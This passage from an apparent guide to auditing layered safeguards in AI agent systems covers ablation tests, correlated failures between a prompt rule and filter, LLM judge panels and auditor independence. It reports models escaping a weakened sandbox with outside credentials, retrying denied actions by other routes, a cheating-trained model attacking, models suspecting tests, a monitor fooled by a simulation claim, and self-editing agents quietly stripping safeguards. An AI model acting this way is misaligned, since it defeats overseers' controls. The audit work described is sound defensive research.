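Fault trees take little effort to build, and they make the auditor's assumptions visible so that others can dispute them. But they contain only the failures somebody thought of, and they don't show how well each mechanism works. A tree for Anthropic's tests would have had a cut set of two, the isolation and the model's training, so it would have shown a backup even if one of them worked poorly. The auditor therefore needs a rule for deciding which mechanisms to include.

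### Deciding which barriers count

Layer of protection analysis, a method from the process industries such as chemicals and oil refining, provides one. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, names the event that starts it and counts only barriers that pass four tests:

- The barrier must be effective, which means that it can stop the scenario by itself and in time.
- It must be independent of the event that started the scenario and of the other barriers counted.
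- It must be dependable. As a rule of thumb, it may fail at most one time in ten when needed.
- It must be auditable, so that somebody can test it and show records of the result.

In Anthropic's case, the isolation fails the independence test. If the scenario starts with a configuration error that opens the internet, the configuration cannot also count as a barrier against that error. The models' training was the only other candidate, and it is not dependable enough to count. By this method, Anthropic had no barrier that counted once somebody had made the error.

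Here is how the shop's mechanisms fare.

| Mechanism and harm | Does it count? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity check, wrong refund | Yes | Ordinary code, separate from the model, blocks the payment before it goes out |
| Prompt rule, wrong refund or address | Barely | It failed in 6 per cent of the auditor's attempts, but an attacker can search for better wording |
| Filter, disclosure | Not yet | It runs on the same model as the agent |
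| Backup copy, wrong address | No | Nobody learns that an address needs restoring |
| Hourly report and manager, runaway action | No | The alert took 48 minutes, the limit is two, and revoking the password did not end the open session |

Analysts also use the method to estimate how often a harm will occur, by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the chance that each counted barrier fails. Suppose that 100 strangers a year ask the shop to change an address and another 100 ask for a refund. If the prompt rule fails 6 per cent of the time, the shop can expect 6 wrong address changes a year. Refunds also have an identity check, and if it misses one case in ten, the shop can expect 0.6 wrong refunds a year, or about one every 20 months.

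The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently, which the next section covers. The one-in-ten rule also suits pumps and valves better than prompts, because prompts can fail more often once someone has studied them.

### Switching mechanisms off

Paper methods rely on what the auditor believes about each mechanism. Ablation tests those beliefs. For the shop, the procedure is:

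1. Build a copy with invented customers and confirm that it has no route to real ones.
2. Write requests that would cause the harm if nothing prevented it.
3. Run them with every mechanism off, to make sure that the harm really occurs.
4. Run them with every mechanism on.
5. Switch off one mechanism, check in the logs that it is off, and run the same requests again.
6. Switch it back on and repeat with the next one, then with pairs.

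The run with every mechanism off is needed to check that the requests can cause harm in an unprotected system. If they are too clumsy to do so, every ablation will look safe, and the auditor will conclude that the shop has backups it does not have.

Isolating the copy needs as much care as testing it. Anthropic's evaluations resembled ablations because the company had deliberately removed the safeguards, and the test environment turned out not to be fully isolated. Auditors face the same risk whenever they switch off a safeguard.

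The results give the margin for each harm. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, define it as:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > τ }

T is the set of mechanisms now working, and T′ is the set that remains after some have failed. The harm rate with only those remaining is h(T′), and τ is the agreed level of harm. The margin is the smallest number of failures that would leave a set with h(T′) above τ. If harm is acceptable with every mechanism on, the margin equals the size of the smallest cut set, a term that So and colleagues take from a fault-tree handbook the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1981.

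A complete answer requires testing every combination of mechanisms switched on or off. The number of combinations doubles with each added mechanism, so four mechanisms give 16 and ten give 1,024. For ten mechanisms, an auditor can instead test the 10 single removals and the 45 pairs, which shows whether the margin is 1, 2 or more. Knowing whether it is 3 or 7 is rarely worth the extra work. To rule out a harm rate above 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, each combination needs 59 runs without any harm. Testing the 55 combinations therefore takes 3,245 runs, while testing all 1,024 would take 60,416.

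### When the layer is the model's own training

An auditor can delete a prompt rule or disconnect a filter, but cannot switch off the model's training, because it is part of the model. Auditors can work around this in several ways, which provide different information.

One way to find these harms is to leave the model's training in place and weaken every other safeguard, which shows how much the training prevents alone. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of them solvable only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Training was therefore a weak barrier in Mythos 5 and a much stronger one in Mythos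 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave worse in real use.

The opposite approach is to assume that the training has failed and test what the other layers would stop. The simplest way is to replace the model with a short program that sends the harmful commands directly. The shop's auditor could have a program order 200 refunds to the wrong people and count how many the identity check blocks. Unlike such a program, a capable model may look for a way around a block. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident with a classifier that denied dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route.

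A badly behaved model is therefore a harder test. Anthropic says it sometimes tests with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the safety training. It also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that a model could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight normally trained models did. Anthropic built it to study the effects of training, but an auditor with access to such a model could put it into a test copy of the system and see which layers stop it. A shop has no such access, but it can try a weaker model from another supplier, as So and colleagues did.

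Training can also hide the loss of a written rule. In a simulated retail shop, So and colleagues removed the instruction to ask customers for confirmation before changing anything. The model still asked before all 136 changes. The rule could matter a great deal for a model without that habit, which an auditor who saw only this result might miss.

### An experiment with four safeguards

*Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, measures what happens when a system gradually loses safeguards that back each other up. The agents in the study improve themselves by editing the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed model. After each edit, an automatic test compares the new version with the old one on a batch of tasks, and the agent keeps the edit if the new version passes. An operator who shortens a long prompt and then checks for problems does much the same by hand.

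The main experiment took place in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. The agent has notes with login details. In the harmful version of a task, the note for the app it needs contains another user's working login, and the harm is using it. The starting system had four written safeguards:

- An owner label names the person each note belongs to.
- A matching rule allows a login from the notes only if it matches the requester's own.
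- An account check, after login, confirms that the account is the requester's.
- A caution rule forbids acting on anyone else's account.

Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations. They called a combination protected if its harm rate was at most 0.05. These are some of the results.

| Safeguards left | Harm rate |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 0 |
| Owner label only | 0 |
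| Matching rule only | 0.008 |
| Account check and caution rule | 0.058 |
| Caution rule only | 0.167 |
| Account check only | 0.417 |
| None | 0.692 |

Either the owner label or the matching rule is enough on its own to protect the system. Removing any one safeguard leaves the system protected, but removing both the label and the rule raises the harm rate to 0.058, just above the threshold. The starting margin is therefore 2.

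That figure depends on a small difference. When So and colleagues resampled the tasks, the account check and the caution rule were classed as protected 46 per cent of the time. The starting margin would have been 3 with a threshold of 0.10, or with the original threshold if the audit had not counted the account check itself as a misuse of the login. A margin is easy to understand, but an auditor should always report the harm rates behind it.

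### Why harm tests miss a lost backup

If an editor deletes one safeguard and tests the result, but another safeguard still blocks the harm, So and colleagues call the deletion masked. On fresh tasks, masked deletions produced new harm (harm that the previous version had not caused) at a rate of 0.016, compared with 0.422 for deletions that left the system unprotected.

The second kind is easy to notice and the first is not. The automatic tests used batches of 40 tasks, of which about four offered a chance to do harm. After a masked deletion, the system is still protected, so it causes harm on at most 5 per cent of such tasks. The chance that all four show no harm is at least 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so a batch has at most about a 19 per cent chance of revealing the deletion. At the measured harm rate of 1.6 per cent, that chance is about 6 per cent.

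In most of the experiments, So and colleagues proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each of eight steps. When the test accepted any version that solved more tasks than the last, five of six systems ended up unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left.

A much larger harm audit ran each new version 120 times on harmful tasks and rejected it if harm exceeded 0.05 or if any new harm appeared. None of the six systems became unprotected, but five finished with a margin of 1, meaning that only one sufficient safeguard remained. The audit measured only how each version behaved at the time, and a version with one sufficient safeguard behaves as well as a version with two. The audit could therefore accept versions that removed backups and reject only a version that removed the last sufficient safeguard.

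So and colleagues also tried an environment in which each harm had only one safeguard. There, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the laxer test had accepted. A large enough ordinary harm test is therefore quite good at protecting a sole mechanism but poor at protecting a backup.

Some safeguards also make the system slower or less successful, which gives an editor a reason to remove them. In a simulated operations service called OpsSim, the agent had to clear old entries within a few steps, and asking the owner first used up a step. With three steps allowed, the agent completed 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. Such a deletion will pass a statistical test that screens out improvements due to chance, because the improvement is real.

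Larger tests made this worse. In one setting, the safeguards lowered success by 15 percentage points. All six systems stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, which were too small to establish the gain from deleting the safeguards. When the batches grew to 40 tasks, they were large enough to establish the gain, and all six systems lost their protection. Similarly, if the shop's identity check annoys enough real customers, staff who run a careful trial of the refund process will find that removing the check improves sales. An auditor should look hardest at the safeguards that reduce performance the most, because staff have the best reasons to remove them.

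### What a weaker model did

The missing backups showed up when So and colleagues ran the final systems with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The six systems that had passed the large harm audit caused no harm with DeepSeek, but misused another person's login in 21 per cent of runs with Qwen3-30B. One system from a different test had only the matching rule left, and its rate rose from 2.5 per cent to 57.5 per cent.

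The two models relied on different safeguards. For DeepSeek, the owner label and the matching rule were interchangeable. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner label:

| Safeguards left | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- |
| Owner label and at least one other | 2 of 200 runs |
| Owner label only | 9 of 40 runs |
| No owner label | 89 of 200 runs |

A safeguard that looks redundant with one model may be the only one that works with another. An auditor should therefore record the model's name and version with every margin, and run a new audit when the model changes.

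The size of the effect needs careful interpretation because Qwen3-30B completed only about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. When So and colleagues switched to two stronger models instead and looked only at systems still protected under DeepSeek, those that had passed laxer tests did just 2.5 percentage points worse than those that had passed the strict statistical test. They examined what happens when an operator changes models without another audit, but did not estimate how often operators do so.

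### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four experiments by So and colleagues, a language model could rewrite everything in the system except this text. All four resulting systems kept their safety text, and the harm rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B. They also completed more ordinary tasks than the systems from any other free-rewriting experiment. But this remedy requires knowing which text matters for safety. One agent left the protected rules unchanged but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

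A similar problem appeared with GEPA, an existing tool that optimises prompts automatically. It kept every safety rule word for word in all three final systems, but in two of them it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still obeyed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one system and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. An auditor who compares the safety rules before and after an update would find no difference. Three runs of the tool are too few to show how common the problem is.

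Another remedy is to test each new version with one safeguard removed at a time and accept it only if every reduced version stays protected. None of the six AppWorld systems became unprotected under this rule. With Qwen3-30B, they caused harm in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent for the systems that had passed the large harm audit. Both approaches used a similar amount of testing. This is probably the study's most useful result for an auditor, because it suggests using a fixed number of runs to test single removals instead of running more tests of the complete system.

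The method also has drawbacks. In OpsSim, where safeguards used up steps, keeping them lowered success on ordinary tasks by 35 percentage points. Each reduced version had only 30 runs, so a version with a true harm rate of 10 per cent had an 18 per cent chance of passing. The method also checks whole safeguards, not their wording, and the agent weakened the matching rule in all three free-rewriting experiments that used it.

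The study covers two simulated environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards. So and colleagues introduced most of the deletions themselves. Of the 177 predictions they registered in advance, 113 held and 49 failed. The study explains well how testing can miss a lost backup, but it does not establish how often this happens in deployed systems.

### Single removals in the shop

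The shop's auditor now applies the method to refunds and address changes. Before testing, the auditor and the shop agree that at most 10 per cent of strangers' requests may succeed. The auditor poses as a stranger in 200 requests of each kind and repeats them with different mechanisms turned off.

| Switched off | Wrong refunds | Wrong address changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
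| Identity check | 12 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Prompt rule | 0 of 200 | 171 of 200 |
| Both | 168 of 200 | 171 of 200 |

With every mechanism on, 6 per cent of the wrong address changes succeed, which is within the limit. With only the prompt rule off, 86 per cent succeed. Removing one mechanism is therefore enough to exceed the limit, so the address change has a margin of one. The model refused the other 29 requests without being told to, but that is only 15 per cent of attempts, too few to count as a backup. The identity check makes no difference here because it is only in the refund code.

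For wrong refunds, the harm exceeds 10 per cent only when both mechanisms are off, so the margin is two. The test also provides much better evidence about the identity check than the earlier audit, in which 12 requests reached it. With the prompt rule off, 168 requests reached the check and it blocked them all, which rules out failure rates above about 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

These results depend on the agreed limit. If the shop had chosen 5 per cent, the address change would already be over the limit and have a margin of zero. The refund's margin would drop to one, because the prompt rule alone lets 6 per cent through. The auditor should settle the limit before seeing the numbers, or the shop will be tempted to pick a limit that makes its system look safest.

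The runaway action has a margin of zero under any reasonable limit, because the planted error caused damage even with every mechanism switched on. Disclosure needs a different kind of test, because switching off the prompt rule and the filter one at a time cannot show whether the same wording would get past both.

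## Testing whether backup mechanisms fail together

To find out whether the shop's filter is a real backup against disclosure, the auditor has to try the same requests against both the prompt rule and the filter, and measure how often a request that defeats the rule also defeats the filter.

### Counting the joint failures

The auditor writes a large set of requests for other people's data, discards those that the model refuses even with both mechanisms off, and keeps 1,000 that make it leak the data. The auditor then runs these 1,000 requests three times.

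| Mechanisms switched on | Leaks in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt rule only | 40 |
| Filter only | 50 |
| Both | 20 |

The rule fails on 4 per cent of the attempts and the filter on 5 per cent. If they failed independently, both would fail on 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 of attempts, or 2 leaks in 1,000. The auditor found 20 leaks in 1,000. If the attempts are unrelated to each other and the true average is 2 leaks, fewer than one in a trillion such tests would produce 20 or more.

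The filter is 95 per cent effective on the whole set, but as a backup it needs to catch the 40 requests that get past the rule. It would miss only 2 of those at its overall miss rate of 5 per cent. It actually misses 20, so it is 50 per cent effective as a backup.

It is still worth having, since it halves the leaks. But suppose the shop tolerates leaks on at most 1 per cent of such attempts. Someone who multiplied the two failure rates would expect 0.2 per cent and report a margin of one. The true rate is 2 per cent, so the system exceeds the limit even with everything switched on. An attacker trying requests like these at random would need about 50 attempts to get through, rather than 500, and could then reuse the wording that worked.

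The correlation between the two kinds of failure puts this on a scale where 0 means independence:

r = (0.02 − 0.04 × 0.05) / √(0.04 × 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

The test works only if both mechanisms face the same requests. If the auditor had tried the rule on one batch and the filter on another, the failure counts of 40 and 50 would be compatible with any number of joint failures from 0 to 40. The requests also have to be varied, because a thousand rewordings of ten tricks are closer to ten separate attempts than to a thousand.

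Reading the 20 joint failures shows where they come from. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests came from a customer posing as staff.

| Kind of request | Attempts | Rule fails | Filter fails | Both fail | Independence predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer poses as staff | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| All others | 900 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0.4 |

Requests from people posing as staff are harder to handle, and two mechanisms will both do worse on hard requests even if they have nothing in common. This raises the expected number of joint failures from 2 to about 6. The most likely explanation for the other 14 is that the agent and the filter run on the same model.

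### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have allowed for joint failures since the 1970s with the beta-factor model, which Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply to AI. The model assumes that a fixed share of each layer's failures, β, has a cause that hits every layer at once, and that the rest occur independently. If two layers each fail with probability p, then:

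P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures shared by both layers, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The shop's two layers fail 4 and 5 per cent of the time, so p is their average, 0.045. A β of 0.43 gives 0.01935 + 0.00066, or about 0.020, which matches the 20 leaks. Roughly 43 per cent of the failures are therefore common to both layers.

If the shop adds a third layer with the same weakness, such as another filter on the same model, the coincidence term becomes a cube and almost vanishes, but the common term doesn't change. Leaks fall from 20 in 1,000 to about 19. By contrast, Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, a standard for safety electronics, gives an expected β of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse equipment. With a β of 0.05, the shop's original two layers would leak about 4 times in 1,000.

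The model's weak point is its assumption that some requests are certain to defeat every layer of the same kind. Some requests may just be harder than others, with none certain to get through. Data on pairs of layers cannot distinguish these cases, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge after an outside replication of their work. They compare two models that give the same results for pairs, with each reviewer missing 10 per cent of faults and a correlation of 0.44 between reviewers' misses. With three reviewers, all three miss the same 4.65 per cent of faults under the first assumption and 3.20 per cent under the second. With nine, the figures are 4.64 and 0.94 per cent. The shop's 19 leaks are therefore a pessimistic forecast, and an auditor who wants to know what a third layer would add should test all three together.

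### Looking for the shared cause

Counting joint failures shows that two mechanisms fail together but not why. In an AI system, the auditor should check at least seven possible causes.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both mechanisms | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | The wording that persuades the agent also persuades the filter | Run the filter on a different model and repeat the test |
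| Training data | Models from two suppliers have learned the same blind spot | Read the joint failures and look for a theme |
| Prompt | The agent and the filter use the same definition of customer data, which omits delivery notes | Compare the two texts |
| Configuration | One setting exempts email from both | Change each setting in the test copy and see what stops working |
| Credentials | The agent's login can also edit the filter's rules | List everything that each login can change |
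| Supplier | An outage takes down the filter, and replies go out unchecked | Cut the connection in the test copy |
| Reviewers who rely on the agent's own account | The agent writes "identity confirmed" and the reviewer approves | Slip in some false summaries and count how many the reviewers catch |

The last cause is easy to overlook because a human reviewer seems different from a model. Anthropic's older monitor made the same mistake when it accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation.

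Replacing one component at a time is the most informative check. Suppose the auditor runs the shop's filter on another supplier's model. Alone, the new filter misses 80 of the 1,000 requests, compared with 50 for the old one. With the prompt rule on as well, only 6 leak, where independence predicts 3.2. The new filter is worse by itself and a much better backup. A shop that chose its filter by the overall score would pick the wrong one. (It should also compare how many harmless replies each filter blocks.)

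Nuclear regulators also check whether backups could fail together when they review digital controls. In NUREG/CR-6303, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1994, the analyst divides the protection system into blocks and assumes that all blocks with the same software fail at once, however unlikely that seems. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the analyst then checks whether anything sufficiently different remains to shut down or cool the reactor. The method lists six ways systems can differ: design, equipment, function, the people who built them, the signals they read and their software.

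An auditor can do this for the shop in an afternoon, without knowing any failure rates. The auditor assumes that the model is wrong everywhere it runs. The identity check would still block a wrong refund, but nothing would stop a disclosure. This review is deliberately harsh because it ignores the leaks the filter does catch, which is appropriate when the harm can't be reversed.

### Twenty-seven programs

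The classic experiment on shared failure concerned programs written by people. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. Its promise depended on the versions failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put this to the test. (Leveson later investigated the Therac-25.)

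Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which the experimenters had corrected after an earlier study, and agreed not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

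Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed together. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the conclusion that the hypothesis that the versions fail independently can be rejected at the 99 per cent confidence level.

The students had not copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suspected instead that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

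The experiment refutes the claim that separate development is enough to guarantee independent failure. It covers one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is elsewhere. A vote among versions may still be useful, but simply multiplying their failure probabilities exaggerates its value. Proponents of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misstated what they had done and claimed.

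Testing cannot settle whether very reliable mechanisms fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this point about software that lives depend on. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, independence predicts one joint failure in a million. To rule out a higher rate at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need about three million attempts without a joint failure.

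The old question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions of the same program. If a shop asks a model to write a second identity check, and the same model wrote the first, there is less reason to treat the two checks as independent than there was for the students' programs.

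### Whether different language models make different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger dataset of 349 models, most of whose questions had ten options, models chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

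Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An auditor who checked only the suppliers' names would have called those two models independent.

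This measure shows that when two models are both wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way. But an auditor checking a filter mainly needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same question, because a disclosure gets out whenever the agent and the filter both fail, whatever the reasons.

A study of legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), comes closer. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

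### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better, and they may poll several in case one is wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of nine judges from seven model families adds over a single judge. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who labelled the same pair.

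To turn correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, suppose each vote's error has variance v and each pair of errors has correlation r. The average of n votes then has variance (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r), while the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If nine judges are worth two independent votes, then 2 = 9 / (1 + 8r), so 1 + 8r = 4.5 and the correlation r is 0.4375, or about 0.44. As the number of judges n grows, the equivalent number of independent votes m approaches 1/r, which is about 2.3. At this correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

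Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391 between judges in the main test, which makes the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

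Several obvious remedies failed. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 votes, because the best judges misjudged the same items.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. This disagreement does not explain away the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and RewardBench has definite answers.

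*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar finding with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83.

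The gain in independence did not always lead to better decisions. The mixed panel of 11 was right on 91.5 per cent of those pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models alone. A weak judge adds errors as well as variety to a majority vote.

Safety layers usually work differently from a vote, so these studies apply to them only in part. A panel is right only when a majority of its judges are right, but a single working filter can block a leak. Kohli's judges were each wrong about 32 per cent of the time, and all nine were wrong 5.1 per cent of the time. If those errors were missed leaks and any one judge could block a reply, nine judges would let through about a sixth as many leaks as one. If their errors were independent, they would let through almost none. Correlated layers can therefore still prevent many leaks, though each layer that can block a reply also blocks some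 harmless ones.

Auditors can use the effective number of votes to avoid reading too much into agreement between mechanisms. It cannot replace the joint-failure count, which measures how often the mechanisms fail together, the quantity that matters in the shop.

### Which alignment techniques share failure modes

Shared weaknesses can also come from the methods used to train a model. Dung and Mai took seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail:

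- Safety costs more performance than developers will accept.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment).
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

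Their table gives these results.

| Technique | Conditions it withstands |
| --- | --- |
| Training on human ratings (RLHF) | Cost, collusion |
| Training on an AI's ratings (RLAIF) | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Cost |
| Debate between AIs before a human judge | Pretended alignment; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity | All except pretended alignment and poor carry-over |
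| Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains but does not act | All except cost; sudden jumps and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs | All except cost and poor carry-over |

The three techniques at the top of the table fit most easily into current training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. They find debate and representation engineering a more promising pair, because poor carry-over is the only weakness in the table that clearly defeats both.

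A tick in such a table is a judgement based on argument rather than measurement, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table does not always match their text. For example, they list iterated amplification in the table as withstanding pretended alignment and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. More importantly, two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition can still fail on different occasions, so the analysis shows where joint failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

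A supplier may say that its model has had three kinds of safety training. If all three are from the top of the table, an auditor should count them as one layer until someone tests them separately, which an operator such as the shop usually can't do.

### Grading the auditor's independence

Auditors increasingly use AI to read transcripts and write tests, so they can have the same blind spots as the system they audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions, which concern control of the auditor, shared components, and the evidence. The question about control includes financial independence, which auditing codes already regulate.

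| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What its AI tools share with the system | What the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, with some tools, guardrails or hosting in common | Logs that the provider controls |
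| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component, and a separate route to the data | Records that secure hardware certifies as they are made |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a weakness in any one can spoil the result. If a supplier will not disclose what its model is built from, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. Suppose the shop pays an outside auditor, who sorts the transcripts with the agent's own model and tools on the agent's host and reads logs from that host. The grades are 2, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem when they used a model that had been involved in the attack for much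 of their reading.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use their scheme to calculate how many faults different audit arrangements would catch. An internal team that checks an agent with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs, would find and report 5.9 per cent of the missed faults of two types, but none of those involving altered logs or secret coordination between agents. In another comparison, an external firm using the audited agent's model family would catch 8.9 per cent of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different tools and certified records would catch 51.6 per cent.

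These figures are estimates, not measurements. The 5.9 per cent figure assumes that 90 per cent of a same-family auditor's misses are common-cause and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander state that other plausible values give results from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. Their model also leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors find on their own. The figure for different model families is based on Kohli's judges, which were not performing audits.

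The overall grade can also hide large differences between audits. In the worst case, one audit with a grade of 1 catches 51.6 per cent and another catches nothing, and even the better one would fail the minimum that Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest for high-risk systems. The three separate grades are therefore more useful than the single one, but they don't measure coverage. A log that nobody can alter may still omit 3,000 of 10,000 replies, so the protocol requires each important record to state what it covers.

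The question about shared components is the strongest part of the proposal, and it is missing from existing codes of auditor independence. An auditor can answer it in a paragraph, and the shop's auditor could raise the grade from 0 to 1 just by sorting the transcripts with a different supplier's model and tools.

### When another layer makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra layers of protection can reduce safety, not just fail to improve it. He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites, and he described three ways this could backfire.

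An added layer can itself cause the failure. A new monitor, for example, needs access to what it monitors, and that access can be misused. Suppose the shop adds five monitoring tools, each with its own login to the customer database, and each login has a 1 per cent chance a year of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 5 per cent a year. Knight and Leveson mention the same danger in hardware, where redundancy can lower reliability by adding parts that can fail.

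People may also do less when they think someone else is checking. The support manager skims the flagged replies because the filter has already checked them, and the engineer stops improving the filter because the manager reads the replies. The diagram still shows two checks, but each is weaker because people are relying on the other.

Finally, an organisation may use its extra safety to take more risk. The shop's filter halves leaks from 40 to 20 in every 1,000 attempts. If the shop then gives the agent more work, so that it faces 3,000 attempts instead of 1,000, there will be 60 leaks, more than the 40 it had without the filter. A manager who wrongly assumed the safeguards fail independently would expect only 2 leaks per 1,000 attempts, or 6 in total, and so would be more willing to take the extra risk.

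Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a related result about two checks in a row. If the second check misses exactly what the first misses and also blocks some harmless items, the error rate among the items let through rises. For example, if 40 of 1,000 replies are leaks and the second check blocks 60 harmless replies and no leaks, the share of leaks among the replies that go out rises from 4.0 to 4.3 per cent. The number of leaks stays at 40, so the customers are no worse protected, but they gain nothing from the second check, which only blocks harmless replies.

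Sagan explains how redundancy can backfire but doesn't show that it usually does. The shop's filter prevents 20 leaks in every 1,000 attempts, so removing it because of his argument would be a mistake. Shirking and risk-taking also depend on how people respond to having a backup, and managers can influence that response.

The objection does give the auditor more to check than whether a second layer exists. When both layers are tested on the same requests, the second should catch a useful share of what the first misses. It should have no more access than it needs, so a tool that only reads replies should not be able to change accounts. Each layer needs a named person who is responsible for it and sees its results separately, or one layer will make up for the other's failures without anyone noticing. If the shop wants to give the agent more to do because a filter is in place, it should base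 that decision on the 20 leaks it measured. At that rate, doubling the number of attempts would cancel the filter's whole benefit.

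## Choosing between retrofit, redesign and withdrawal

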